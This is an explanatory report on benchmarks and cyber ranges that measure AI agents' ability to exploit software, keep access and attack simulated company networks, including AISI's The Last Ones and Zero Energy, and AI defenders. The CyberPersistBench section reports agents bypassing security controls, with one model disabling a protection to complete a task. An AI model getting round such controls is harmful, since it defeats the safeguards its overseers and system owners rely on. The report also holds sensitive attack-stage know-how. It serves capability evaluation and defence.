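A grading program checks every flag. To test whether an agent can read memory, for example, the grader puts a random number in memory and checks whether the agent's code returns it. It runs three rounds, each with a new number, and awards the flag only if all of them succeed. An agent can submit as often as it likes and keeps any flag it earns.

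The next table shows how many of the 41 vulnerabilities each model brought to each stage in the best of three runs, without guidance from the test software.

| Stage reached | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ran the flawed code | 41 | 41 | 40 | 41 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 23 | 24 |
| Gained control inside the barrier | 35 | 13 | 16 | 12 |
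| Got past the barrier | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ran its own code | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If Lee and Brumley had counted only crashes, GPT-5.5 would have looked about three-quarters as capable as Mythos Preview. The barrier separates the two models far more clearly. Mythos Preview's results also show that the upper stages were possible within 300 turns. Its runs cost about $204 each on average, compared with $51 for GPT-5.5, but the other models often stopped making progress well before they ran out of turns.

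When Cheng and colleagues added the runs in which the test software coached the model, Mythos Preview's total rose to 21 of 41. GPT-5.5 reached the top on two with OpenAI's own scaffold. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* gives Mythos Preview an average of 9.90 flags out of 16 with coaching, or 62%. A newer model, Claude Fable 5, scores 78% on the tracker site LLM Stats' *ExploitBench*. The site describes this as the share of challenges in which the model captures the target, but if it is the average share of flags, it should be compared with Mythos Preview's 62% rather than its 21 of 41. Claude Fable 5 is the only model the site lists, and its score deserves less trust than the published runs.

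### Keeping access after a break-in

An attacker who has broken in can lose access when a machine restarts or its owner changes a password. *CyberPersistBench*, published in September 2026, uses 203 tasks to test whether an agent can keep its access. Each task starts with the agent holding a restricted account on the target. The agent has 40 turns to set up a harmless test program, or another means of access, that will survive disruption. The evaluators then cancel the original account, stop processes, and restart services or the whole machine, as the task requires. After each disruption they check for a new random value, so that an old message can't pass as proof that the program is still running.

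The tasks have six levels, and an agent gets credit for a level only if it has also passed all the earlier ones:

1. The agent writes valid files for the chosen method.
2. The target system registers them.
3. The installed program or access works under normal conditions.
4. It still works after the agent loses its original access.
5. It recovers when services restart or processes stop.
6. It comes back after the larger reset specified in the task, such as a reboot.

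Five models used the same basic scaffold, with three attempts per task. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which each model passed:

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 6 | Full success | Integrity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.9 | 56.2 | 48.3 | 44.8 | 42.4 | 77.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.1 | 49.8 | 43.8 | 40.9 | 40.4 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-pro | 70.0 | 50.2 | 44.3 | 40.9 | 37.9 | 73.4 |
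| GLM-5.2 | 58.6 | 43.3 | 35.5 | 32.5 | 31.5 | 69.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 47.8 | 36.0 | 29.1 | 28.1 | 27.6 | 64.0 |

Most failures happened early. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote valid files on 75% of tasks but got the system to register them on only 56%. Once an installation worked, it usually survived everything that followed. As with attack scripts, judging the files by reading them would have overestimated the models' abilities.

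The integrity score is the percentage of tasks on which legitimate applications stayed healthy and the agent started no duplicate or conflicting processes. Full success requires integrity as well as survival, so its rate is always slightly below the level 6 pass rate. DeepSeek-V4-pro, for example, passed level 6 on 40.9% of tasks but fully succeeded on 37.9%. A high integrity score means little alone, because failed runs can also leave applications healthy. In one such run, Kimi K2.6 never wrote a file, and the business application it was supposed to protect remained healthy.

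A task counts as solved if one of three attempts succeeds, so a model that succeeded exactly once on each task it solved could score 42.4% while failing in about 86% of its attempts. The highest published figure, 44.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's Codex scaffold, leaves out 22 tasks on which safety policies blocked all three attempts. Counting those tasks as failures lowers the figure to 39.9%, below the model's score with the basic scaffold.

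Agents also did better in four categories where the system reports problems quickly, such as installing a service. Average success in these categories was between 40% and 47.5%, compared with 19.2% for programs that run on a schedule or after an event and 16.3% for methods that change which program the system loads. *CyberPersistBench* suggests that delayed or indirect feedback may explain the lower rates, but the categories also differ in other ways, so this explanation still needs a direct test.

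The researchers compared the same models on 128 tasks, with and without security controls like those in real systems. The controls cut GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 40.6% to 13.3% and DeepSeek-V4-pro's from 40.6% to 10.9%. Agents often treated a refusal by the controls as an ordinary error and repeated nearly the same command. But some bypassed the controls, and GLM-5.2 completed one task by disabling the protection. The controls were fixed in advance, and no human defender responded to what the agents did.

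### From separate skills to a whole attack

In single-target tests, much of an attacker's work is already done. In a CTF challenge, the agent knows where to look and that a solution exists. In ExploitBench, it is given the fix for the flaw and can earn the top score by taking control of roughly one browser tab rather than the whole computer. In CyberPersistBench, it starts after the break-in. A model could do well on all of these and still be unable to choose a target, find an unknown weakness or recognise which stolen password matters.

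Multiplying an agent's scores from separate tests of each stage doesn't reliably predict how often it would complete the full attack. Suppose an agent succeeds in 70% of attempts at each of three stages. If the outcomes were independent, it would complete all three in about 34% of attempts (0.7³). The true figure could be as high as 70% if the same attempts failed at every stage, or as low as 10% if no attempt failed at more than one stage. Even this range assumes that each stage starts from the same conditions as in its own test. In a real attack, a clumsy exploit might crash the machine that the agent needs for the next stage.

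The multi-host tasks in *CyberPersistBench* show some of this loss. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-pro each began an installation on at least one target machine in 67.7% of those tasks, but GLM-5.2 began one on every target in only 33.8% and DeepSeek-V4-pro in only 23.1%. In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview similarly solved 73% of expert CTF tasks but finished The Last Ones in only 3 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security reports that the models that succeeded in AISI's later hardened network had to combine what they learned across several systems and repair their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier ranges.

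A low score on a narrow test can also understate a model's ability to carry out a full attack. GPT-5.5 scored far below Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, but it matched Mythos Preview on AISI's expert tasks, and The Decoder reports that it became the second model to complete AISI's simulated company attack. Attacking a weakly defended network may not require anything as hard as breaking out of a modern browser engine, and an attacker who can't exploit one flaw can often look for an easier way in.

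## Simulated company networks

Building a cyber range takes far more work than preparing a single target, because every machine, account and connection changes what the agent can try next.

### How a range is built

A firewall divides an invented company's network into two segments. The office segment contains twenty workstations, a printer and a file server. The server segment contains the customer database. The firewall lets only the IT administrator's workstation connect from the office to the database.

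The builders then add a planted route, a sequence of weaknesses that makes the range solvable. The agent starts with an ordinary employee's account in the office segment. An old setup guide on the file server includes a password that the administrator still uses. That password opens the administrator's workstation, where a script contains the database login. The agent's goal is to return a random string from one customer's record.

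This range has four milestones: reading the setup guide, logging in to the administrator's workstation, connecting to the database and returning the string. An agent that reaches only the second has shown that it can recognise and reuse a password, but it failed to connect to the database. The other nineteen workstations are also part of the test, because the agent can't tell at first which one belongs to the administrator and may spend most of its budget on the wrong machines.

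Real ranges often have more segments. One exercise in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) imitates a technology company with about 20 machines in seven segments, including separate ones for workstations, public services and network management. When the agent starts, the network still contains traces of an earlier break-in, such as malicious software. The score is the number of machines the agent gains full control of, so an agent can score well without finding any particular document.

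AISI builds its ranges from virtual machines on physical servers that it controls. Ghanem explained that the institute had considered a cheaper design, in which containers share a network and software imitates the firewalls. It rejected this design because containers would have made it hard to include operating systems other than Linux or to monitor the network realistically. He also said that programs that generate ranges automatically can combine weaknesses from a list, but struggle to produce a coherent story in which a clue on one machine explains something on another.

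Existing ranges were of limited use to AISI. Many were for training people, and these often taught one weakness at a time and restricted what the player could do. Others suited the reinforcement-learning systems of the early 2020s. Ghanem suspected that few good ranges existed because the people who could build them were busy defending real networks.

The starting position affects the difficulty as much as the layout does. AISI's ranges give the model initial access because, according to Ghanem, attackers have many ways to get it and the institute wanted to know what a model could do next. But "initial access" can mean anything from a network connection without an account to an administrator's login, so two ranges with the same number of steps may be very different tests.

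### The Last Ones

In The Last Ones, the 32-step attack that AISI estimated would take a human about 20 hours, the agent's only goal is to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. To reach it, the agent has to explore the network, exploit flaws, steal login details, move between machines and figure out how unfamiliar software works. AISI describes its ranges as expert-built networks whose vulnerabilities form sequential attack chains, so the 32 steps follow a route the builders laid out.

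A run can produce more text than a model can read at once. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the scaffold handles this with context compaction, which shortens the record of earlier steps so that the agent can continue. Compaction can itself cause a failure if it removes a password that the agent needs later.

In AISI's April 2026 results, Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps over ten runs and finished three of them. Claude Opus 4.6 came next, averaging 16 steps and finishing no runs. If AISI had counted only finished runs, Opus 4.6 would have scored the same as a model that never got past the first machine.

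Mythos Preview's ten runs averaged 22 steps, or 220 in total. The three finished runs account for 96 of these, so the other seven averaged about 18 steps, a little over half of the route.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 runs. GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10, although Digital Watch had reported 2 of 10 from an earlier AISI evaluation. With only ten runs per model, these differences are imprecise. But evaluators should still record the exact version they test, because two checkpoints with the same product name, Mythos Preview, had three and six successes.

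The tests had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so an agent that noisily tried every available attack scored as well as one that moved quietly. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems on its own, once someone had given it access to the network. That conclusion is reasonable, and it is serious because many small organisations have weak defences. The scores may also understate the models' capabilities, as Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens.

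### Cooling Tower

In an industrial range such as AISI's Cooling Tower, evaluators can check for outcomes besides whether the agent has found data. Ghanem suggested simulating the controllers that operate industrial equipment and checking whether the agent could affect them.

The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the range. Evaluators could start some runs in the industrial part to find out whether such a model can attack it, but those runs would no longer test the whole attack. Comparing them with runs from the usual starting position would show whether the obstacle was the industrial equipment or reaching it.

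The newer checkpoint solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 runs, so it could handle both parts at least some of the time. No model had solved it before, as The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* also noted. The result doesn't show whether the earlier checkpoint already had the industrial skills, because the two checkpoints may differ in those as well.

### The arithmetic of chained steps

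If an agent completes each of an attack's *n* steps with the same probability *p*, regardless of what happened before, its chance of completing all of them is *pⁿ*. Over the 32 steps of The Last Ones, a 95% success rate per step gives about a 19% chance of completing the whole attack, and a 98% rate gives about 52%.

Small improvements on each step therefore produce large improvements in the share of runs an agent finishes. Under these assumptions, an agent would have to complete each step 96.3% of the time to finish 30% of runs, and 98.4% of the time to finish 60%. An evaluator who tested the steps one at a time would need a great many runs to detect that per-step improvement.

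Retries raise the figures further. If the agent can try each step up to *r* times, and each try independently succeeds with probability *p*, its chance of completing a step is 1 − (1 − *p*)ʳ, because it fails the step only when every try fails. Its chance of completing all 32 steps is (1 − (1 − *p*)ʳ)³².

| Chance of success per try | One try per step | Two tries per step | Three tries per step |
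| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 0.08% | 27% | 77% |
| 90% | 3.4% | 72% | 97% |
| 95% | 19% | 92% | 99.6% |
| 98% | 52% | 99% | over 99.9% |

An agent that fails one in five attempts at a step would almost never complete the attack if it had only one attempt per step, but it would complete about three-quarters of its runs if it had three. Being able to notice and fix mistakes is therefore extremely valuable to an attacker. For the same reason, a defender who blocks an intruder after the first failed attempt could prevent far more attacks than one who makes each step slightly harder.

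The table assumes that all the steps are equally hard, and the results from The Last Ones fit that assumption poorly. Mythos Preview finished 3 of its 10 runs, which would correspond to a success rate of 96.3% per step. At that rate, its failed runs would have stopped after about 12 steps on average, but they reached about 18. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, which would correspond to a constant rate of about 95.3%. It should have finished about two runs in ten at that rate, but it finished none. Ten runs per model are too few to be conclusive, but both results suggest that the harder steps came later.

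One hard step can determine the whole score. Suppose an agent always completes 31 of the 32 steps and completes the other one 30% of the time. It will finish 30% of its runs, and only improving at the hard step can raise that rate. Its average success rate per step is 97.8%, and the formula would predict 49% from that average.

### Why the steps are not independent

The formula also treats the steps as independent, but an agent that misreads the network's layout early on may make the same wrong choice at every later decision point. The steps also share one token budget, so an agent that uses 60 million of its 100 million tokens on the first machine has only 40 million left for the rest.

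*Autonomous Adversary* (Mamun, Gaber and colleagues, May 2026) describes a Canadian experiment on an isolated network of Windows machines. The network ran Active Directory, the Microsoft system many companies use to manage accounts and permissions. The experiment had two attack scenarios, one with nine tasks and the other with ten. Each task had its own sign of success, such as a file that the agent had managed to read. In the harder scenario, the agent began with administrator access to one server and had to reach a file that only administrators of the whole network could open.

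The agent attempted each scenario under three conditions. In the first, an expert gave it a list of the tasks. In the second, it wrote its own list from the objective and some background information. In the third, it had only the objective and what it could discover from its starting position. With the expert's list, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 each completed all nine tasks in the easier scenario. No model completed more than six of the ten tasks in the harder scenario.

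These figures are the best of several runs, so they are weak evidence of how often a model would succeed. The agent and the judge that decided whether it had completed a task used the same underlying model. Mamun and colleagues checked the judge's verdicts by hand for the runs with an expert's list, but not for the other runs, in which the tasks varied more.

When the agents wrote their own lists, the number of tasks they completed was a poor predictor of the outcome. Opus 4.5 completed 19 of its 20 tasks in the easier scenario. The one it failed was obtaining the administrator's login details, but it found another way in and read the protected file. Sonnet 4.5, working only from the objective, completed 16 of 20 tasks and never reached the file. The formula would count both runs as failures because each missed at least one step, while a score based on the final goal would count the Opus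 4.5 run as a success.

Retries were not independent either. In that Sonnet 4.5 run, the agent tried 15 times to obtain the administrator's login details and failed each time, using about 260,000 tokens. If each try had an independent 20% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would have been about 96%. More likely, the tries shared a cause of failure that repetition could not remove. Mamun and colleagues saw the same pattern in other runs, where successive attempts differed only superficially.

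Some agents carried on as if a failed step had succeeded. In another Sonnet 4.5 run, the agent failed to find new login details but went on using an old administrator password on other machines. The password didn't work on the next target, and the run ended short of its goal because the search for login details had failed several steps earlier.

### An open set of ranges

AISI has not released The Last Ones, so outside researchers can't run it. In June 2026, a Fudan University team published *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), which provides a set of ranges that anyone can download, along with software that sets them up, runs the agents and checks the results. The benchmark has web tasks and post-exploitation tasks (what an attacker does after getting in).

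The web tasks contain 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real applications, including shops, blogs and business software. The team planted 36 of these flaws. Another 56 are known flaws, and the other 18 are "zero-day" flaws, which were not public when the team found them. The agent starts with a website's address and has to explore the site. Agents found flaws less often when they lay deeper in the site. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws two interactions away from the starting address and 11% of those six away.

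The post-exploitation tasks use eight ranges with 156 machines in total. Of these, 43 lie on a planted route, and the other 113 are decoys or supporting services. A few machines connect each segment to the next, so the agent must take control of one of them to reach the next segment. Although the tasks are called post-exploitation, the agent receives the addresses of the entry points and must break into the first machine itself.

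The agent proves that it controls a machine by writing a marker file there. A program looks for the file, which must be in a protected directory if the task requires administrator rights. This tests the same kind of access on every machine and needs no judge model. However, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their checks may miss partial progress or a valid route they had not foreseen.

Several of the ranges are less passive than The Last Ones. Some contain honeypots, fake services that attract intruders and expose them. Some run antivirus software or restart machines during the attack. A restart cuts off an agent that has not set up a lasting way in. In selected ranges, another AI agent acts as a defender and reacts to repeated failed logins or noisy scanning.

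The team tested six combinations of model and scaffold, with three attempts at each task and up to three levels of help. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, did best on both kinds of task. Its average success rates were:

| Information given to the agent | Web tasks | Post-exploitation tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting address or addresses only | 16.1% | 31.7% |
| Also the vulnerable pages (web) or a map of the network (post-exploitation) | 32.1% | 32.5% |
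| Also the type of each flaw (web) or details of specific weaknesses (post-exploitation) | 33.0% | 46.3% |

On the web tasks, the main obstacle was finding the right page, since naming the vulnerable pages doubled the success rate and naming the type of flaw added almost nothing. In the networks, details of the weaknesses helped but a map hardly did. Even with both, GPT-5.5 succeeded on fewer than half of the post-exploitation tasks. It therefore had difficulty carrying out a long attack as well as finding one.

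These percentages probably don't refer to all 156 machines. The published figures for single attempts all correspond to whole numbers out of 41 (GPT-5.5's 31.7% is 13 of 41), and 41 is close to the number of machines on the planted routes, 43. Reading 31.7% as a share of all 156 would make the break-in seem much wider than it was.

The other models scored much lower. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 15.0% on the post-exploitation tasks without hints, excluding 12 attempts that ended in refusals. GPT-5.5's results varied between attempts. In one range, it attacked a machine with a ready-made tool and failed, but in another attempt it wrote its own exploit and took control. Counting a task as solved if any of the three attempts succeeded raises its score from 31.7% to 43.9%.

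In one of the harder tasks, which no agent solved, the agent had to break into a company wiki, search it for login details, use them to open the company's code repository, and find a flaw in an application by reading its code. Agents broke into the wiki but didn't search it thoroughly, so they never discovered the rest of the route. A single-target test would have recorded the break-in as a complete success. PentestGPT-V2, a scaffold designed for security testing, also failed the task.

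The defences had mixed results. When antivirus software removed a malicious file, agents could alter the file and regain access. But they repeatedly set off honeypots and left warnings in the logs, which a human defender could have used to find them. Liu and colleagues concluded that current systems could not yet reliably carry out an attack from start to finish.

That conclusion held for the models tested, under fairly tight limits. Each post-exploitation attempt was limited to 500 steps and two hours. Without hints, the average attempt took between 81 and 111 minutes, depending on the model, so the time limit probably cut some attempts short. The benchmark also leaves out phishing, attacks on cloud accounts, and attacks on Windows domains, the kind of network that Mamun and colleagues used.

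By December 2026, the conclusion no longer held for the strongest models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that, in every completed run, both models had solved Zero Energy, a hardened range with no planted route. They had much more time than the agents in AgentCyberRange. Help Net Security gives a median of 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, about 21 times Liu and colleagues' limit. Extra time alone is unlikely to explain the success, because the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed Zero Energy in every attempt. The goals also differed, since an agent could solve Zero Energy by obtaining one administrator's password data, while AgentCyberRange rewarded agents for taking over as many machines as possible.

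## Hardened and defended networks

The Last Ones had no defenders or defensive tools, although Ghanem had described such tools as part of AISI's approach to building ranges as early as February 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports that the institute planned to add endpoint detection (software that watches each computer for signs of an attack) and real-time incident response (acting against an intruder during the attack).

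Builders can make a range harder by adding security controls, leaving out the planted route, or adding a human or automated defender that responds to the attacker. Each change tests a different ability, as the invented company from the previous section can illustrate. There, the agent found an administrator's password in an old setup guide and used it to log in to the administrator's workstation.

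If the builders add a control that requires a physical security key as well as the password to log in to that workstation, the agent needs the technical skill to get around the key. Failed attempts don't change the obstacle, so trying again can still help.

If they instead delete the setup guide and update all the software, nobody knows whether a route to the database exists. The agent has to look for weaknesses that the builders overlooked and decide when to give up on an idea, which is closer to research than to following clues. The evaluators can't run a solution script to confirm that the range works, set milestones along a route they don't know, or estimate how long a human would take to follow it. If every agent fails, the range may be impossible to solve.

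Finally, suppose the guide stays where it was, but a security team gets an alert whenever an ordinary employee's computer connects to the administrator's workstation. The weaknesses are as easy to exploit as before, but the agent now has to avoid detection, finish before the team acts, or find a way back in after the team has removed it. Irregular treats evasion and network attack as separate domains in its single-skill challenges.

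### Hardening and active defence

Defenders harden a network before an attack, for example by closing unnecessary services, replacing weak passwords and dividing the network into segments. In active defence, they notice an intruder during the attack and respond. Antivirus software has elements of both, since it reacts during the attack but only in ways that someone set up beforehand.

A small extension of the arithmetic for chained steps shows how the two work together. Suppose each try at a step succeeds with probability *p*, the agent can retry as often as it likes, and each failed try has a probability *d* of getting it thrown out for good. After a failure that nobody notices, the agent is back where it started, so its chance *s* of completing the step satisfies *s* = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*s*. Solving for *s* gives:

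*s* = *p* / (1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*))

The chance of completing 32 such steps is *s*³². The results for two values of *p* are:

| Chance that a failed try gets the agent thrown out | Each try succeeds 80% of the time | Each try succeeds 60% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 45% | 13% |
| 50% | 2.3% | under 0.1% |

If nobody is watching, hardening that only makes each try less likely to work slows the attacker but doesn't stop the attack. When one failure in ten leads to eviction, the same hardening cuts the attacker's chance of success from 45% to 13%. Hardening that closes a route completely reduces *p* to zero, so retrying that route never works. The figures are only illustrative, because real agents also run out of budget and real defenders are more likely to notice some failures than others.

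### Zero Energy

AISI's Zero Energy range has strong controls and no deliberately planted attack route, but almost no active defence. The institute spent five months building it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Its network has three Active Directory forests, one each for corporate, management and research. A forest is a self-contained set of accounts and permissions, so an administrator in one doesn't automatically have rights in another.

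According to Help Net Security, the protections include single sign-on (one login for several services) for staff and a dedicated workstation for administrators' most sensitive work. The company signs or encrypts its internal traffic, which makes it harder for an intruder to read or alter. Endpoint protection monitors the machines for malicious activity.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the security design. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* says that the review found no complete route to the goal, but its source is another site's summary. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. The forecast failed within the year, which suggests that even experts struggle to judge how hard a network is when they don't know a way through it.

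The agents started on a Kali Linux machine connected to the network, with no login details for any of the company's accounts. Their goal was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network. To prove they had done so, they had to recover the password hash of the built-in Administrator account there. A password hash is a scrambled form of a password that the system stores instead of the password. AISI gave the agents this objective but no hints about how to reach it.

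In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An unrelated infrastructure problem cut GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run short. If the runs were independent, the 95% lower limits on the true success rates are about 78% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 76% for GPT-6 Astra. Either model might therefore fail one run in five, but neither is likely to fail most of the time.

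The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, but Mathur and Engadget don't say how many attempts it made, so its failure is hard to interpret. The upper limit on its success rate would be about 22% if it failed all of 12 runs, and 63% if it failed all of three. The Astra results show that the range can be solved, so Sol didn't fail because the range was impossible.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, while the older GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. According to Diario TI, the median costs are based on OpenAI's public prices, and AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. The version OpenAI released in mid-November may behave slightly differently, as the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview did.

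The agents also attacked the hardened services in a way that was new to AISI, by forming hypotheses and designing experiments to test them. According to Help Net Security, this work drew on network protocol analysis, operating system internals, and cryptography. It is good evidence of the ability that a range without a planted route is supposed to test, because an agent that had only memorised common attacks would probably have run out of things to try.

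The jump from no successes to complete success probably exaggerates the difference between the generations. Scoring a long attack only on its final goal magnifies such differences, as the arithmetic of chained steps showed. Irregular found a large but less extreme improvement on CyScenarioBench, where GPT-5.6 Sol had an average success rate of 27% and GPT-6 Astra had one of 59%. On Irregular's FrontierCyber tests, which use real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved only 39% of the Hard challenges and none of the Elite ones.

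### Conditions that made Zero Energy easier or harder

AISI disclosed many ways the test differed from a real attack. The table sorts them by whether they make the models look more or less capable than they are.

| Condition | Effect on how capable the models look | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A router error gave access to internal systems | More capable | The agents could skip the outer defences |
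| No security team or incident response | More capable | Nobody investigated alerts or shut the agents out |
| Some Windows protections switched off | More capable | Login secrets held in memory were less secure |
| Software updates from before September 2026 | Slightly more capable | Flaws fixed since then may still have been open |
| A narrow goal | More capable | The agents didn't have to find, copy or destroy any data |
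| Cyber safeguards switched off | More capable than the public product | The public versions may refuse or block the same requests |
| No real users and no neglected old systems | Less capable | Both give real attackers easy ways in |
| Internet access switched off | Less capable | The agents couldn't look anything up or download tools |
| Limited scaffold and budget, no human help | Less capable | AISI says that improving any of these could raise the results |
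| A small network without cloud services | Could be either | There was less to search, but there were also fewer ways in |

The router error is the most awkward problem for a test of a hardened network. It let the agents make connections that appeared to come from inside the range, so they could reach protected services and the servers that manage accounts without first taking over the company's externally reachable machines. They still had no login details, so most of the attack remained, but the result doesn't show that the models would have got through the outer defences. AISI described the starting position as "assumed compromise", which is common in professional security tests but was unintentional here.

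AISI's review missed the error, according to Diario TI. Missing such an error is a particular risk in a range without a planted route. When there is a planted route, evaluators can compare an agent's path with it and quickly spot a shortcut. In Zero Energy any path might be legitimate, so they have to check whether each one used a realistic weakness or a mistake in the simulation. Mathur reports that AISI will strengthen the isolation between parts of the next version and test starting positions both outside and inside the network. Running both would measure the ability to get in separately from the ability to take over once inside.

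The missing Windows protections include Credential Guard, which keeps login secrets in a protected part of a computer's memory. AISI turned these protections off because they didn't work well with nested virtualisation (running one virtual machine inside another), which it used to simulate the network. Using stolen login details is one of the main ways to move between machines, so the missing protections may have helped the agents considerably. The network's outdated software matters less, since many real companies are also a few months behind on updates.

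The lack of a security team probably matters more than either. GPT-6.2 Astra's run times give a rough idea of how quickly a team would have had to act. A team that noticed the agent after two hours and took another four to shut it out would have stopped the median run more than nine hours before it finished, but would have been too late to stop the fastest run. The same team would have stopped GPT-6 Astra's median run over 36 hours before it finished, so the newer model's speed is a security problem in itself.

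Several of these conditions affect the claim about real companies much more than the comparison between models. If GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the same version of the range, it had the same router error, missing protections and freedom from interference, and still failed. Zero Energy is therefore strong evidence that the Astra models are better than their predecessor at attacking hardened systems, but weaker evidence of how they would do against a company whose security team is actively defending its network.

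AISI regards the results as a minimum. In a passage quoted by Engadget, it says the new behaviour it saw suggests that the models' capabilities "likely exceed what we have shared". That is plausible for the technical work, where more time or a better scaffold could only improve the results. It doesn't follow that the models would do better than this in a defended network, because Zero Energy gave them no reason to avoid detection.

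### AI agents as defenders

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (April 2026) uses AI agents as defenders. A defending agent regularly checks system logs and network traffic for signs of an attack, such as failed logins, scanning and unauthorised programs. It can then add firewall rules, stop programs, change passwords, isolate machines or set up decoys. A human security team would be the most realistic opponent, but keeping one on duty for every run would be expensive, and its members would become familiar with the range.

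The defender has much more information than the attacker. It has a description of the network, administrator passwords and access to the monitoring tools, while the attacker is given an entry point and has to discover the rest. This is reasonably realistic, although many real security teams have less complete records.

The researchers first tested the idea on two small networks from MHBench, an open-source range platform. Both the attacker and the defender used Claude Opus 4.6, and each session lasted an hour. The attacker's score was the number of flags it captured:

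| Defence | Network of 6 machines | Network of 30 machines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One agent protecting one important machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30, depending on the machine |
| A separate agent on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One agent with control of every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

Protecting one machine did little to stop the attacker. In the smaller network, the defender secured the main web server within five minutes, but the attacker broke in through a second web server with the same flaw. In the larger network, ten web servers shared a flaw, so securing one hardly hindered the attacker. The central defender was as effective as having a defender on every machine and much cheaper, at $1.31 instead of $63 in the larger network.

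In the paper's results table, attackers facing a single protected machine still captured between 60% and 70% of the flags. That is above the range in the paper's summary, which says defenders reduced attackers' success to between 0% and 55%. The paper's measure also overstates defensive success, because it counts every uncaptured flag as one that the defender prevented, including the ten that the attacker missed in the larger network when there was no defender. One defender therefore scored 33% even though the attacker captured as many flags as it had without a defender.

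Defenders achieved the zeros by hardening the network early, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether an AI agent can recognise an intruder and choose a sensible response. In the smaller network, the central defender secured all six machines within three minutes, whereas an attacker needed 29 minutes to capture its first flag when the network was undefended. In the larger network, the successful defenders set the machines' firewalls to reject all connections by default, which made every server unreachable.

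The score counted only captured flags, so a defender lost no points for making the network useless. A real company couldn't protect its online shop by disconnecting it. In one run, the defender locked itself out of the machine it was protecting because it blocked all connections before making an exception for its own. The integrity check in CyberPersistBench, which tests whether legitimate applications keep working, would be a good addition because a defender could then earn full marks only if customers and employees could still do what they needed to.

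The researchers also tested alias2-mini, a small model that a company can run on its own computers. It captured no flags as an attacker on MHBench, but its result as a defender was within one flag of Opus 4.6's. This makes sense if defending mainly meant applying standard hardening quickly, which takes much less skill than finding a way in.

The small model did worse in a harder setting. The team used two larger ranges from the company CYBER RANGES, where the defender had a 30-minute head start. One was the technology company's network described in the previous section. With Opus 4.6 defending it, the attacker progressed three times more slowly and compromised 45% fewer machines. Alias2-mini detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6 did, but it didn't replace the existing passwords and it locked itself out. The attacker still compromised 11 of 13 machines, as many as without a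 defender.

Two of the organisations behind the paper have a commercial interest in the findings. Alias Robotics makes alias2-mini, and CYBER RANGES supplied the larger networks. That is no reason to dismiss the results, but independent researchers should replicate them, especially since the larger networks are not public.

### Twenty attacks on two networks

Much of the same team used the two larger ranges again in June 2026. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) mainly tested whether investigators could still tell government-linked hacking groups apart if all of them used AI. The team instructed Opus 4.6 to imitate five such groups, including North Korea's Lazarus Group. Every attack also faced an AI defender, so the study provides evidence about defence as well.

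The five imitated groups each attacked each of two networks twice, once with Opus 4.6 defending and once with alias2-mini, for 20 experiments in total. The defender started 30 minutes before the attacker, which then had about five and a half hours. One network was the technology company, and the other was a military training scenario with a healthcare provider and a government agency that had separate accounts, firewalls and network segments.

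Balassone and colleagues classed all ten attacks on the technology company as compromises, and all ten on the military network as successful defences or stalemates. They conclude that the network's layout alone determined who won, regardless of which group the attacker imitated or which model defended.

The labels make this pattern look a little cleaner than it was. The study's rule was to count an attack as a compromise if the agent gained control of the whole domain or spread to at least three machines, and as defended if it took at most one. Two attacks fit neither category because they took two machines each, but the study labelled one a compromise and the other a defence. The one labelled a compromise took the two firewalls at the edge of the technology company's network. The one labelled a defence took two machines in the military network after the defender's session had ended.

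Scoring only wins and losses also hides how much the choice of defender mattered. In the technology company, attackers took an average of 4.6 machines when Opus 4.6 was defending and 9.8 when alias2-mini was. The smaller model lost more machines against each of the five imitated groups. Each combination was tested only once, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but its direction probably isn't due to chance.

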